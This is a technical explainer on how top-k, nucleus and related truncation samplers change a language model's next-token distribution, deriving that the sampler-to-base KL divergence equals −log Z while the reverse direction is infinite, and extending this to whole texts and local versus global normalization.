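# Forward and reverse KL divergence when top-k or nucleus sampling truncates a language model

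## What do top-k and nucleus sampling do to a model's distribution?

Language models write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a program draws one token at random according to those probabilities. Top-k sampling and nucleus (or top-p) sampling discard the less probable tokens before the draw and scale up the probabilities of the rest so that they again sum to one.

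The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is information theory's usual measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, so it is an obvious way to measure that change. But it is not symmetric. The divergence from the truncated distribution to the original is finite and usually small, while the divergence in the other direction is infinite. Developers also use KL divergences to limit how far a model drifts during training, so it matters which direction they compute.

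### From scores to a sampled token

At each position the network computes one real number per token, the token's logit. Vocabularies run to tens of thousands of tokens, or around a hundred thousand, according to Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. A function called the softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

The exponential of any real number is positive, so every token gets a probability above zero, even if it makes no sense in context. A token whose logit is 20 below the highest still has about two billionths of the top token's probability. (In practice, a computer may round the smallest values to zero.) The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes with probability above zero, so the support of the full next-token distribution, the base model p, is the entire vocabulary.

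The program then draws a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again, until it draws an end-of-text token or hits a length limit. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. Aboulalaâ pictures the draw as a dart thrown at a line of length one, cut into pieces whose lengths are the tokens' probabilities. Throwing at the unaltered line, called ancestral or pure sampling, gives exact samples from the model. Truncation removes the smallest pieces and stretches the rest back to length one.

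### The kept set and the retained mass

A truncated sampler does four things before each draw. It sorts the tokens by probability, chooses a kept set S, sets the probability of every token outside S to zero, and divides the probabilities inside S by their sum. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Typical Sampling*, write this in a general form that covers all the common methods:

q(v) = p(v) / Z if v is in S, and 0 otherwise, where Z = Σ_{v in S} p(v)

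Here q is the truncated sampler and Z is the retained mass, the total probability that the base model gives to the kept set. The lost mass is 1 − Z. The support of q is S and nothing else. (The sorting is a convenience. As Meister and colleagues point out, a selection algorithm finds the same set without it.)

The methods differ only in how they choose S. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, with the same k at every position. *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (Fan, Lewis and Dauphin, 2018) used k = 10. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose total probability is at least some threshold. The program finds this set by adding tokens from most to least probable until their total reaches or passes the threshold. The "p" in "top-p" is this threshold, a number such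 as 0.95, not the distribution p.

Suppose a vocabulary has five tokens, A to E, with base probabilities p = (0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.07, 0.03). Top-k with k = 3 keeps A, B and C, so the retained mass is Z = 0.90. The running totals for the first four tokens are 0.50, 0.75, 0.90 and 0.97, so top-p with a threshold of 0.95 keeps A to D. The sampler then divides their probabilities by the retained mass, Z = 0.97, rather than by the threshold.

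| Token | Base model p | Top-k, k = 3 | Top-p, threshold 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.556 | 0.515 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.278 | 0.258 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.167 | 0.155 |
| D | 0.07 | 0 | 0.072 |
| E | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| Retained mass Z | 1 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Truncation sets the probability of each removed token to zero and multiplies the probability of every surviving token by the same factor, 1/Z, which is about 1.11 under top-k and 1.03 under top-p. The relative odds within the kept set therefore stay the same, so A is still exactly twice as probable as B.

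Nucleus sampling always retains at least the threshold mass, and it exceeds the threshold by less than the probability of the last token admitted (here the excess is 0.02, and D has probability 0.07). Top-k does not bound the retained mass in this way. If a thousand tokens are equally likely at some position, top-k with k = 40 retains a mass of 0.04, while nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.95 keeps 950 tokens. If one token instead has probability 0.99, nucleus sampling keeps only that token, with Z = 0.99, while top-k still admits 39 others. Holtzman and colleagues' main argument against a fixed k was that it is too small where the distribution is flat and too large where it is peaked. They also observed that the scaling factor varies far more from position to position under top-k than under nucleus sampling.

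Top-k sampling with k = 1 always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 1 leaves the base model's distribution unchanged.

Other rules for choosing S fit the same formula. Min-p sampling (Nguyen, Baker et al., 2024, *Turning Up the Heat*) keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the largest one. Locally typical sampling keeps the tokens whose surprise, −log p(v), is closest to the distribution's average surprise, adding tokens until their total probability reaches a target mass. This set may exclude the most probable token. With a target mass of 0.2, one of the settings Meister and colleagues tested, locally typical sampling would keep only token B in the example and drop A.

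A temperature T divides all the logits by T before the softmax, so values above 1 flatten the distribution and values below 1 sharpen it. Temperature never removes a token on its own, but many programs combine it with truncation. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) explains that the order then matters for nucleus sampling. The five-token example uses T = 1. At T = 2, its probabilities become roughly 0.35, 0.25, 0.19, 0.13 and 0.09. Top-p at 0.95 now keeps all five tokens if it is applied after the temperature and four if it is applied before. Top-k keeps A, B and C either way, but their mass in the flattened distribution is only about 0.78. The retained mass Z therefore depends on which distribution p refers to, and anyone who reports it has to state whether p already includes the temperature.

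### Why developers truncate, and whether it still helps

Fan and colleagues generated short stories from written prompts. Beam search, which extends several promising candidates in parallel to find a text of high total probability, gave them short, generic sentences and phrases copied from the training data. Fully random sampling sometimes picked a very unlikely word, and the model continued badly from there because such mistakes do not occur in the training text. As a compromise, they drew each word from the ten most likely.

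Holtzman and colleagues studied the problem more systematically. They used each method to generate 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens from GPT-2 Large, a model with under 800 million parameters, and compared them with human text. One measure was perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probability to a text's tokens. Pure sampling produced text with higher perplexity than human writing, while maximization produced text that was too predictable and fell into loops. Nucleus sampling came closest to human perplexity and scored best on a combined measure of human-judged quality and diversity. The researchers blamed the problems with pure sampling on an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that are individually improbable but together get too much probability.

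Even a thin tail can matter over a long text. Aboulalaâ supposes that implausible tokens hold 3% of the probability at each step, the same share that top-p removes in the five-token example. Over 500 tokens, pure sampling would draw about 15 of them, and the chance of drawing none is around one in four million. This calculation assumes that the share is 3% at every step and that the tail really is implausible. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, gave a partial theoretical defence of truncation by proving that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has nonzero probability in the true distribution of language.

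GPT-2 is much weaker than current models, and newer evidence suggests that the benefit of truncation depends on the model and the temperature. La Rosa tested thirteen open-weight models of 1.7 to 12 billion parameters on school mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions. Six of them lost between 17 and 38 percentage points on the multiple-choice test when the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, mostly because their outputs rambled on to the length limit or never stated an answer. On the fragile models that he also ran with truncation, every truncation method recovered accuracy at 1.3. On the models whose accuracy held up, truncation made almost no difference at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, which bracket most vendors' defaults. The largest gain in 96 comparisons was 3.3 points.

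I don't think these results rule out a benefit from truncation. The tests used only 50 questions per task, and the upper confidence bound on the largest gain was 9 points, so they could have missed a moderate benefit. They also left out open-ended writing, which both methods were designed for.

Truncation remains common. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) describe top-k, top-p and min-p as the mainstream methods in *Min-k Sampling*. According to La Rosa, the server in llama.cpp, a widely used open-source program for running models, enables all three by default, with k = 40, a top-p threshold of 0.95 and a min-p fraction of 0.05. Commercial services' defaults are less clear, since Aboulalaâ calls nucleus sampling the default at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but cites no source. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 5 returns an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k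 to a non-default value, so users cannot adjust any truncation it applies.

### Two directions of KL divergence, and what to call them

A KL divergence is an average of log-ratios between two distributions' probabilities, and either distribution can supply the average:

KL(q‖p) = Σ_v q(v) log [q(v) / p(v)]

KL(p‖q) = Σ_v p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

KL(q‖p) can be estimated by drawing tokens from the truncated sampler q and averaging log(q/p), and KL(p‖q) by drawing tokens from the base model p and averaging log(p/q). A token that the averaging distribution never produces adds nothing to the sum, and one that it rarely produces usually adds little. *FlowCPO* (2026), a paper on another family of generative models, identifies this as the key difference between the directions. Natural logarithms give the result in nats and base-2 logarithms give it in bits; 1 nat is about 1.443 bits. Both divergences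 are zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Two coins show the asymmetry of KL divergence, one fair and the other landing heads 90% of the time. Averaged over the fair coin's tosses, the divergence is 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats. Averaged over the biased coin's tosses, it is about 0.37 nats. The first figure is larger because half of the fair coin's tosses are tails, which have only a 10% probability under the biased coin.

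Both directions of KL divergence are standard in training language models. Ordinary training minimizes a divergence averaged over the corpus, which Aboulalaâ shows is equivalent to maximum likelihood. The penalty that keeps a model near its starting point during reinforcement learning, as in OpenAI's InstructGPT, is a KL divergence averaged over the output of the model being trained.

Researchers usually call the two directions of KL divergence "forward" and "reverse". These names specify the order of the arguments, but the distributions being compared vary between papers. Amos (2026), in *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions*, defines the forward KL as KL(p‖q) and the reverse KL as KL(q‖p), and adds that the names presuppose a fixed p and a q being optimized. Other papers keep that order but use different fixed distributions. In *An Introduction to Variational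 Inference* (2021), the fixed distribution is the true one, and the other approximates it. In two reinforcement learning papers, it is a frozen reference model (*Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, 2026) and the model before its latest update (*CPGD*, 2025).

The names "forward KL" and "reverse KL" are especially ambiguous for truncation because neither distribution is being optimized to match the other. Once k or the nucleus threshold is chosen, the base model's distribution p and the truncated distribution q are both fixed. If the base model is the reference, KL(q‖p) is the reverse KL. But if a developer trains a copy of the base model to imitate text from the truncated sampler, q is the fixed target, and the forward KL runs from q to the copy. Before the first training step, the copy still equals p, so this forward KL is also KL(q‖p).

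Naming both distributions avoids the confusion. The sampler-to-base KL is KL(q‖p), averaged over the sampler's output, and the base-to-sampler KL is KL(p‖q), averaged over the base model's output. Where the older names are unavoidable, the base model is the fixed reference, so the sampler-to-base KL is the reverse KL and the base-to-sampler KL is the forward KL. In the five-token example with k = 3, the sampler-to-base KL averages over only A, B and C. The base-to-sampler KL also includes D and E, which the base model produces one time in ten and the sampler never produces.

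## Why is one KL direction finite and the other infinite?

On the kept set S, the truncated sampler q is the base model p divided by the retained mass Z, so q/p is 1/Z for every surviving token. Outside S, q is zero. The sampler-to-base KL is finite because this zero is in the numerator of its ratio, whereas the base-to-sampler KL is infinite because the zero is in the denominator.

### The sampler-to-base KL is −log Z

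Split the sum that defines KL(q‖p) into kept and removed tokens:

KL(q‖p) = Σ_{v in S} q(v) log [q(v) / p(v)] + Σ_{v not in S} 0 · log [0 / p(v)]

Every term in the second sum counts as zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, but x log x approaches zero as x does, so the standard convention sets 0 log 0 to zero. In the first sum, q(v)/p(v) is 1/Z, which does not depend on v and can move outside the sum:

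KL(q‖p) = Σ_{v in S} q(v) log (1/Z) = log (1/Z) · Σ_{v in S} q(v) = −log Z

The last step holds because the sampler's probabilities sum to one over the kept set. The result is finite whenever Z is above zero.

Nothing in this derivation depends on how the program chose S, so the formula covers top-k, nucleus, min-p and locally typical sampling alike. These are the values for the five-token example, where p = (0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.07, 0.03):

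| Rule | Kept set | Z | KL(q‖p) in nats | In bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 1 (greedy) | A | 0.50 | 0.693 | 1.000 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | A, B | 0.75 | 0.288 | 0.415 |
| Top-k, k = 3 | A, B, C | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.152 |
| Top-p, threshold 0.95 | A, B, C, D | 0.97 | 0.030 | 0.044 |
| Locally typical, target mass 0.2 | B | 0.25 | 1.386 | 2.000 |

Each halving of the retained mass adds one bit to the divergence. When truncation removes little mass, the divergence in nats is close to the mass removed (0.030 for a removed mass of 0.03, and 0.105 for 0.10).

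A KL divergence is an average of log-ratios, which normally differ from token to token. Here every token the sampler can draw has the same log-ratio, so a single draw gives the exact value.

### One removed token makes the base-to-sampler KL infinite

The same split works for the other direction:

KL(p‖q) = Σ_{v in S} p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)] + Σ_{v not in S} p(v) log [p(v) / 0]

On the kept set p/q is Z, so the first sum is Z log Z. With k = 3 this is 0.9 × log 0.9, or about −0.095 nats, and for any Z it lies between −0.37 and zero. In the second sum q is zero, so token D contributes 0.07 × log (0.07/0), which is infinite, and the first sum's small negative value cannot offset it. A single removed token with positive probability therefore makes the divergence infinite, even if that probability is one in a trillion.

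A zero probability gives a finite term in one direction and an infinite term in the other because the two terms have different limits. Suppose the sampler lowered only E's probability, to a tiny ε instead of zero. As ε shrinks, E's term in the sampler-to-base KL, ε log (ε/0.03), goes to zero. Its term in the base-to-sampler KL, 0.03 × log (0.03/ε), grows without limit, but slowly. It is 0.31 nats when ε is one in a million and still only 6.8 nats when ε is 10^−100. The base-to-sampler KL becomes infinite only when ε is exactly zero, and it is then infinite whether truncation removed 3% of the probability or 0.0003%.

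*I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems* (Csiszar, 1975) defines the divergence of P from Q as infinite unless P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, meaning that any event with probability zero under Q also has probability zero under P. The truncated sampler always meets this condition relative to the base model, since it only produces tokens that the base model could have produced. The base model meets it relative to the sampler only if truncation removed no token with positive probability. That can happen at some positions, for instance when the nucleus includes the whole vocabulary or when the computer had already rounded every removed probability to zero. Then Z = 1 and both divergences are zero.

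KL divergence is the average evidence per token in favour of the true source. Suppose someone watches tokens appear and wants to know whether they come from the base model or from the sampler with k = 3. If they come from the sampler, every token is A, B or C, and each multiplies the odds in favour of the sampler by 1/0.9, or about 1.11. The evidence grows by 0.105 nats per token but never becomes conclusive, so this divergence is finite. If they come from the base model, one token in ten is D or E, which rules out the sampler. That counts as infinite evidence, so the average is infinite too.

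### How large the finite direction can get

Nucleus sampling keeps tokens whose total probability is at least the threshold, so KL(truncated ‖ original) at any position is at most −log(threshold). This is 0.051 nats for a threshold of 0.95 and 0.105 nats for 0.90. The bound holds for every model and context because this divergence depends only on the total probability kept.

For top-k sampling, the k most probable tokens have an average probability at least as high as the average over the whole vocabulary, which is 1/V for a vocabulary of V tokens. Their total is therefore at least k/V, and

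KL(q‖p) ≤ log (V/k)

With V = 100,000 and k = 40, the bound is log 2,500, or 7.8 nats (11.3 bits). A uniform distribution reaches it. Real next-token distributions are never uniform, but the divergence can still be large because k does not determine the total probability of the tokens kept. When a thousand tokens are equally likely, top-k with k = 40 gives a divergence of 3.2 nats, while top-p with p = 0.95 gives 0.051 nats. When one token has probability 0.99, both give at most 0.010 nats.

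Min-p sampling has no small bound either. It keeps tokens with at least a fraction f of the top token's probability, so each of the at most V − 1 removed tokens has less than f times that probability. The lost mass is therefore below (V − 1)fZ, where Z is the kept mass, and the divergence is below log (1 + (V − 1)f). For f = 0.05 and V = 100,000, this bound is 8.5 nats, slightly higher than the bound for top-k with k = 40.

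The finite KL divergence has no upper bound when the kept set is chosen without regard to the model's probabilities. In constrained decoding, a program forces the output into a format such as JSON by removing every token that would break the format and rescaling the rest. This is truncation with a grammar determining S. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the valid tokens made up about 1% of the vocabulary. They held less than 0.53 of the probability at every step and almost none at the first few, where the model gave more probability to starting with ordinary prose. Even a retained mass of 0.53 gives a divergence of 0.63 nats, about twelve times the maximum for top-p at 0.95.

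### The closest distribution on the kept set

Dividing by Z rescales the surviving probabilities proportionally, but this is only one way to make them sum to one. A program could also give all the lost mass to the top token or split it equally among the surviving tokens. A short extension of the derivation above shows that proportional rescaling is special among these options.

Let r be any distribution that gives zero probability to the removed tokens. Wherever r is positive, p(v) = Z q(v), so

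KL(r‖p) = Σ_v r(v) log [r(v) / (Z q(v))] = KL(r‖q) − log Z

The term KL(r‖q) is never negative and is zero only when r = q. So −log Z is the lowest sampler-to-base KL that any distribution on the kept set can achieve, and the truncated sampler is the only one that achieves it. In the five-token example with k = 3, there is a lost mass of 0.10 to hand out:

| What happens to the lost mass | A | B | C | KL to base model, nats |
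|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional rescaling | 0.556 | 0.278 | 0.167 | 0.1054 |
| Equal shares | 0.533 | 0.283 | 0.183 | 0.1067 |
| All to the top token | 0.600 | 0.250 | 0.150 | 0.1094 |
| All to the least likely survivor | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.1277 |

Proportional rescaling gives the lowest divergence, but the margins over the next two options are tiny. Most of the divergence comes from removing D and E, and that part is unavoidable for any distribution on the same kept set.

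The identity also separates the effect of truncation from that of temperature. If a program flattens the example distribution with T = 2 and then keeps A, B and C, its output distribution is roughly (0.443, 0.314, 0.243). The KL from this distribution to the original base model at T = 1 is 0.135 nats, of which 0.105 is −log Z for the kept set and 0.030 comes from the flattening within it.

The base-to-sampler KL is infinite for every distribution that excludes D and E, so it cannot be used to rank the rows of the table or to pick the distribution closest to the base model.

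Csiszar defined the I-projection of a distribution R onto a convex set of distributions as the member of the set with the smallest divergence from R, and showed that a set has at most one such member. The distributions that give zero probability to the removed tokens form a convex set, since any mixture of two of them also gives those tokens zero probability. The truncated sampler is the I-projection of the base model onto this set.

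The identity is then a case of what Csiszar presents as an analogue of Pythagoras' theorem, with KL divergence in place of squared distance. The side from r to q lies within the set, and the side from q to p is perpendicular to it. For convex sets in general, only the inequality KL(r‖p) ≥ KL(r‖q) + KL(q‖p) is guaranteed. Csiszar proved equality for sets defined by finitely many linear constraints, and truncation imposes only one, which is that the kept tokens have total probability 1. He also constructed a case with infinitely many constraints in which equality fails.

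Another of his theorems shows that projecting onto a set and then onto a smaller set inside it gives the same distribution as projecting directly onto the smaller set. This matters because programs often chain truncation methods. If top-k keeps A, B and C and a second filter then removes C, the result is the same as keeping only A and B from the start. The divergences for the two steps are 0.105 and 0.182 nats, which add up to the 0.288 nats for k = 2, apart from rounding.

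### Constrained decoding uses the same identity

Recent work by Reddy and colleagues applies the projection view to constrained decoding. They use the term "projection tax" for the divergence that a format imposes, and propose lowering it by having the model write an unconstrained draft first. With the draft in its context, the model gives more probability to the tokens that the format requires, so Z rises. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this raised the share of a one-billion-parameter model's answers that were both correct and valid from 15.2% to 39.0%.

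The gain is large, but the divergence may not explain it. One of their examples is to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 for x. Ordinary constrained decoding returned 27, which is the intermediate value 2x − 1, while the drafting method returned the correct answer, 14. The draft may have helped simply by giving the model space to work through the steps.

Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, proves the identity line by line and uses it to derive a bound on how far a format can shift a model's average score. For any score between 0 and 1, the shift is at most the square root of half the divergence in nats. The bound is loose, since for the single token with k = 3 it allows a shift of 0.23, while the true maximum is the lost mass, 0.10. Le did not measure the quantities in the bound, so the experiments do not test it.

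In a third application, one distribution determines the kept set and another supplies the probabilities. To get correct solutions to hard problems as training data for a model, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Steer, Don't Tell*, sampled from a "teacher", a copy of the model that had been given a hint, after removing every token to which the model without the hint gave a probability of 0.02 or less. By the identity, the resulting distribution is the closest one to the teacher on the remaining tokens, and the divergence is −log of the teacher's mass on them. If that mass is zero, no projection exists, and their program draws the token from the model without the hint.

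The projection identity guarantees the smallest possible change to the distribution given the kept set, but it doesn't guarantee that the kept set is a good one. In a comparison on 197 problems, the filter achieved its purpose of removing phrases that reveal the hint, cutting matches to a list of them from about 25 per continuation to 0.02. However, it also cut the share of correct continuations from 68.6% to 5.7%.

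### Does any objective choose the kept set?

So far S has been given. Two papers go further and present truncation methods as solutions to optimization problems, but they assume different things.

*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) looks for the distribution that maximizes the average score of its tokens plus the temperature times its entropy, a measure of how spread out it is. Without further conditions, the solution is the ordinary softmax, which gives every token a positive probability. The slope of the entropy term becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero, so moving a little probability onto an unused token always improves the objective. To obtain top-k or nucleus sampling, Ji and colleagues add the condition that tokens outside the top k or the nucleus have probability zero. The solution is then a softmax over the remaining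 tokens.

At temperature 1, this is the projection problem in other words. If the scores are the log-probabilities log p(v), the average score plus the entropy is

Σ_v q(v) log p(v) − Σ_v q(v) log q(v) = −KL(q‖p)

so maximizing it means minimizing the sampler-to-base KL. (Using logits as the scores only adds a constant.) This account therefore explains the division by Z and takes the choice of tokens as an input. Ji and colleagues also show that a quadratic penalty in place of the entropy produces zeros by itself. The resulting method, sparsemax, keeps a set of top-scoring tokens whose size depends on the scores, but its probabilities are no longer proportional to the base model's.

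*Foundations of Top-k Decoding For Language Models* (Noarov, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) derives the set of tokens to keep by minimizing a divergence from the base model plus a fixed penalty λ for each token with nonzero probability. For the sampler-to-base KL, the identity reduces this problem to minimizing −log Z + λ|S|, where |S| is the number of tokens kept. For any given |S|, keeping the most probable tokens is best because it gives the largest Z. The paper proves the same for a broad class of divergences, where the result is much less obvious.

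The best sampler keeps adding tokens as long as each one lowers the divergence by more than λ. In the five-token example, adding B to A lowers the divergence by 0.405 nats, adding C lowers it by 0.182, D by 0.075 and E by 0.030. The best sampler therefore keeps three tokens at λ = 0.1 and four at λ = 0.05. Each added token always lowers the divergence by less than the one before, so a program can find the best number quickly.

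This justifies keeping the top tokens and rescaling them, but not using the same k everywhere. With λ = 0.1, the best number of tokens to keep is 1 when one token has probability 0.99 and 10 when a thousand tokens are equally likely. It also doesn't lead to nucleus sampling, which would keep 950 of those thousand tokens at a threshold of 0.95.

Top-k and nucleus sampling both follow from the projection identity if the objective changes slightly. Top-k sampling gives the smallest sampler-to-base KL possible with at most k tokens. Nucleus sampling uses the fewest tokens that can keep this KL at or below −log(threshold), and it gives the smallest KL possible with that many tokens.

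All of these objectives assume that fewer tokens are better. Noarov and colleagues motivate this by arguing, as Holtzman and colleagues did for nucleus sampling, that the true distribution of language is sparse and the model's tail is mostly noise. The objectives also assume that KL is the right measure of closeness, but there is little evidence for that. The rules in the other three rows of the table of lost mass are also optimal, each for a different divergence in the family that Noarov and colleagues study. They tested the equal-shares rule, and one between it and proportional rescaling, with Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K. At temperatures up to 1.0, the differences from top-k were small, and neither top-k nor the alternatives were consistently better. At 1.5, with λ = 0.01, the alternatives scored 79% to 80% and top-k with a matching k scored 76%.

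Noarov and colleagues also study the problem with the divergence reversed, but their conditions for that case exclude KL because of the infinity described earlier in this section. With the base-to-sampler KL, the objective is infinite for every sampler that removes a token, whatever the value of λ. The only solution is to keep the whole vocabulary and leave the base model unchanged.

### Average and worst case coincide

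The KL divergence belongs to a larger family, the Rényi divergences, which have a parameter α called the order:

D_α(q‖p) = 1/(α − 1) · log Σ_v q(v)^α p(v)^(1−α)

Higher orders α of the Rényi divergence give more weight to the outcomes where q most exceeds p. As α approaches 1, the divergence approaches the KL divergence, which is the average of log(q/p) under q. As α goes to infinity, it approaches the largest value of log(q/p), which is the worst case. Normally the divergence rises with the order. For the fair coin compared with the coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the KL divergence is 0.51 nats and the worst-case log-ratio is log(0.5/0.1), or 1.61.

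Truncation is an exception, which van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, give as their first example. Substituting q = p/Z on the kept set turns the sum into

Σ_{v in S} p(v)^α Z^(−α) p(v)^(1−α) = Z^(−α) Σ_{v in S} p(v) = Z^(1−α)

The logarithm of this is (1 − α) log Z, and dividing by α − 1 leaves −log Z. The order has dropped out. Since q/p takes only one value wherever q is positive, there are no larger ratios for a higher order to emphasize. (In the base-to-sampler direction the orders disagree, and those below 1 are finite.)

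The worst-case version guarantees that truncation multiplies the base model's probability of any token, or any set of tokens, by at most 1/Z. This limit is 1.11 at the example position with k = 3, and it never exceeds 1.053 with top-p at 0.95. For a single token, the average and worst-case values are exactly equal. Over a whole text, Z changes with the tokens already drawn, so the two values generally differ.

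## How does the divergence add up over a whole text?

At a single position, the sampler-to-base KL is −log Z, where Z is the retained mass. Z depends on the tokens before that position. The divergence for the whole text is the sum of −log Z over its positions, averaged over the texts that the truncated sampler generates.

### The sum over positions

For a whole text y, p(y) and q(y) are products of next-token probabilities. At position t, the sampler's factor is the base model's factor divided by Z_t, the retained mass after the first t − 1 tokens. For any text of T tokens that the sampler can write, therefore,

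q(y) = p(y) / (Z_1 · Z_2 · … · Z_T)

log [q(y) / p(y)] = Σ_t −log Z_t

Averaging the second line over texts drawn from the sampler gives

KL(q‖p) = E_{y∼q} [Σ_t −log Z_t]

where E_{y∼q} stands for that average. This is the chain rule for KL divergence, applied to truncation. Le derives the same sum for constrained decoding, on the condition that both distributions stop by the same rule. If a program cuts every text off at 1,000 tokens, then p(y) for a cut-off text has to mean the base model's probability of writing those first 1,000 tokens, whatever would have followed.

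The prefixes have to come from the truncated sampler, because human writing and the base model's own output include contexts that the sampler rarely or never produces, and Z may be quite different there.

There are too many possible texts to average over, so programs estimate the KL from samples, usually by adding up the log-ratios of the tokens drawn. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) proposes a less noisy estimator that replaces each token's log-ratio with the exact KL between the two next-token distributions at that position. With a truncated sampler the two estimators are identical, because every token it can draw at a given position has the same log-ratio, −log Z. The remaining noise comes only from which texts the program samples.

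Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9 adds at most 0.105 nats of divergence per position, or 105 nats (152 bits) over 1,000 tokens. With a threshold of 0.95, the limit over 1,000 tokens is 51 nats. For top-k with k = 40 and a vocabulary of 100,000, the limit is about 7,800 nats, which is too loose to be useful.

The total under nucleus sampling can be far below the limit, because the nucleus often holds more probability than the threshold requires. If Z were 0.99 at every position, the total over 1,000 tokens would be about 10 nats. Each sampled text would still be about 23,000 times as probable under the sampler as under the base model.

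### Averaging Z before taking the log

The average retained mass Z is not enough to compute this sum. Because −log Z rises more steeply as Z falls, a position with very low Z raises the sum by more than high values elsewhere can offset. By Jensen's inequality, the average of −log Z is at least −log of the average Z, and the two are equal only if Z is the same at every position.

Suppose top-k with k = 40 removes essentially nothing at 99 positions, and that a thousand tokens are equally likely at the hundredth. Z is 0.04 at that last position, which adds 3.2 nats to the total. The average Z over all hundred positions is 0.9904, and calculating the total from that average gives 100 × −log 0.9904 = 0.96 nats, less than a third of the true total.

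The error is much smaller for nucleus sampling because Z cannot fall below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, the shortcut understates the total by at most about 0.33 nats per 1,000 tokens.

### Rescaling once instead of at every token

Top-k and nucleus sampling divide by Z at every position, which is called local normalization. A program could instead remove the same texts and rescale once, over all the texts that remain. Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) call this global normalization and compare the two in *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation*.

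Let D be the set of surviving texts, those in which truncation keeps every token at its position, and let p(D) be the total probability that the base model gives them. The globally normalized distribution is p(y)/p(D) for texts in D and zero for all others. Every finished text from the ordinary sampler also lies in D. For such a text, p(y) is p(D) times its global probability, so

log [local(y) / p(y)] = log [local(y) / global(y)] − log p(D)

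and averaging over the local sampler's texts gives

KL(local‖p) = KL(local‖global) − log p(D)

The projection identity for single tokens also holds for whole texts, with the set D of surviving texts in place of the kept set. Among distributions supported on D, the globally normalized one is closest to the base model, at a divergence of −log p(D). The ordinary sampler's divergence is larger by KL(local‖global), which is zero only when the product of the retained masses is the same for every surviving text.

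A two-token text with a top-p threshold of 0.6 shows the difference. The first token is A or B, with probability 0.5 each, so the nucleus keeps both. After A, the next token is certain. After B, the next token has two options, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the nucleus keeps only the first.

| Text | Base model | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then the certain token | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
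| B, then the 0.6 option | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| B, then the 0.4 option | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| KL to base model, nats | 0 | 0.255 | 0.223 |

Local normalization gives all the lost probability to the surviving text that begins with B, because the sampler has already drawn B when it rescales. Global normalization shares it between both surviving texts in proportion to their base probabilities, so A's text remains 5/3 times as probable as B's. The global KL is −log 0.8, or 0.223 nats. The local KL is half of −log 0.6, or 0.255 nats, because only half of the sampler's texts begin with B. The difference of 0.032 nats equals KL(local‖global).

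Local normalization can change which of two texts is more probable. In one example, the first token is A with probability 0.45 or B with probability 0.55. The base model assigns 0.45 to the text starting with A and 0.33 to the surviving text starting with B, while the local sampler assigns them 0.45 and 0.55.

### The chance that a base-model text survives

The quantity p(D) is also the probability that a text drawn from the base model contains no removed token. If Z is the same at every position of a text of fixed length T, then p(D) = Z^T. The product of the retained masses is then the same for every surviving text, so the local and global distributions coincide, and both have divergence −log p(D). In Aboulalaâ's case of a 3% tail over 500 tokens (Z = 0.97, T = 500), p(D) is the same one in four million, and the divergence is 15.2 nats. With Z = 0.99 and T = 1,000, about one base-model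 text in 23,000 survives.

When Z varies, p(D) is the product of the retained masses averaged over the truncated sampler's texts, provided that these texts always end:

p(D) = E_{y∼q} [Z_1 · Z_2 · … · Z_T]

This follows from summing p(y) = q(y) · Z_1 · … · Z_T over the surviving texts. In the two-token case, the product of the Z terms is 1 for half of the sampler's texts and 0.6 for the other half, so its average is 0.8.

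A few short or predictable texts can make up nearly all of this average. Suppose the first token determines whether 10 or 500 more tokens follow, each with probability 0.5, and that Z is 1 for the first token and 0.97 at every later position. About 74% of the short texts from the base model survive truncation, and almost none of the long ones do, so p(D) is about 0.37. The local sampler still produces long texts half the time, and its KL to the base model is 7.8 nats. The globally normalized distribution has a KL of only 1.0 nats, but it produces a long text about once in three million draws.

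The sampler-to-base KL is therefore much lower for the global distribution, which almost never produces long texts, than for the local sampler, which keeps the original balance of lengths. Long texts add more to the local sampler's KL, and the global distribution avoids this increase by making them rare.

### How far apart the two can get, and which writes better

Gareev and colleagues prove that the KL between the local and global distributions, in either direction, is at most T log (1/p_min) for texts of up to T tokens. Here p_min is the smallest probability mass that truncation can keep at any position. It equals the threshold in nucleus sampling and k/V in top-k sampling, where V is the vocabulary size. For the 512-token texts in their experiments, the bound is 54 nats for nucleus sampling at 0.9 and about 3,200 nats for top-k with k = 100.

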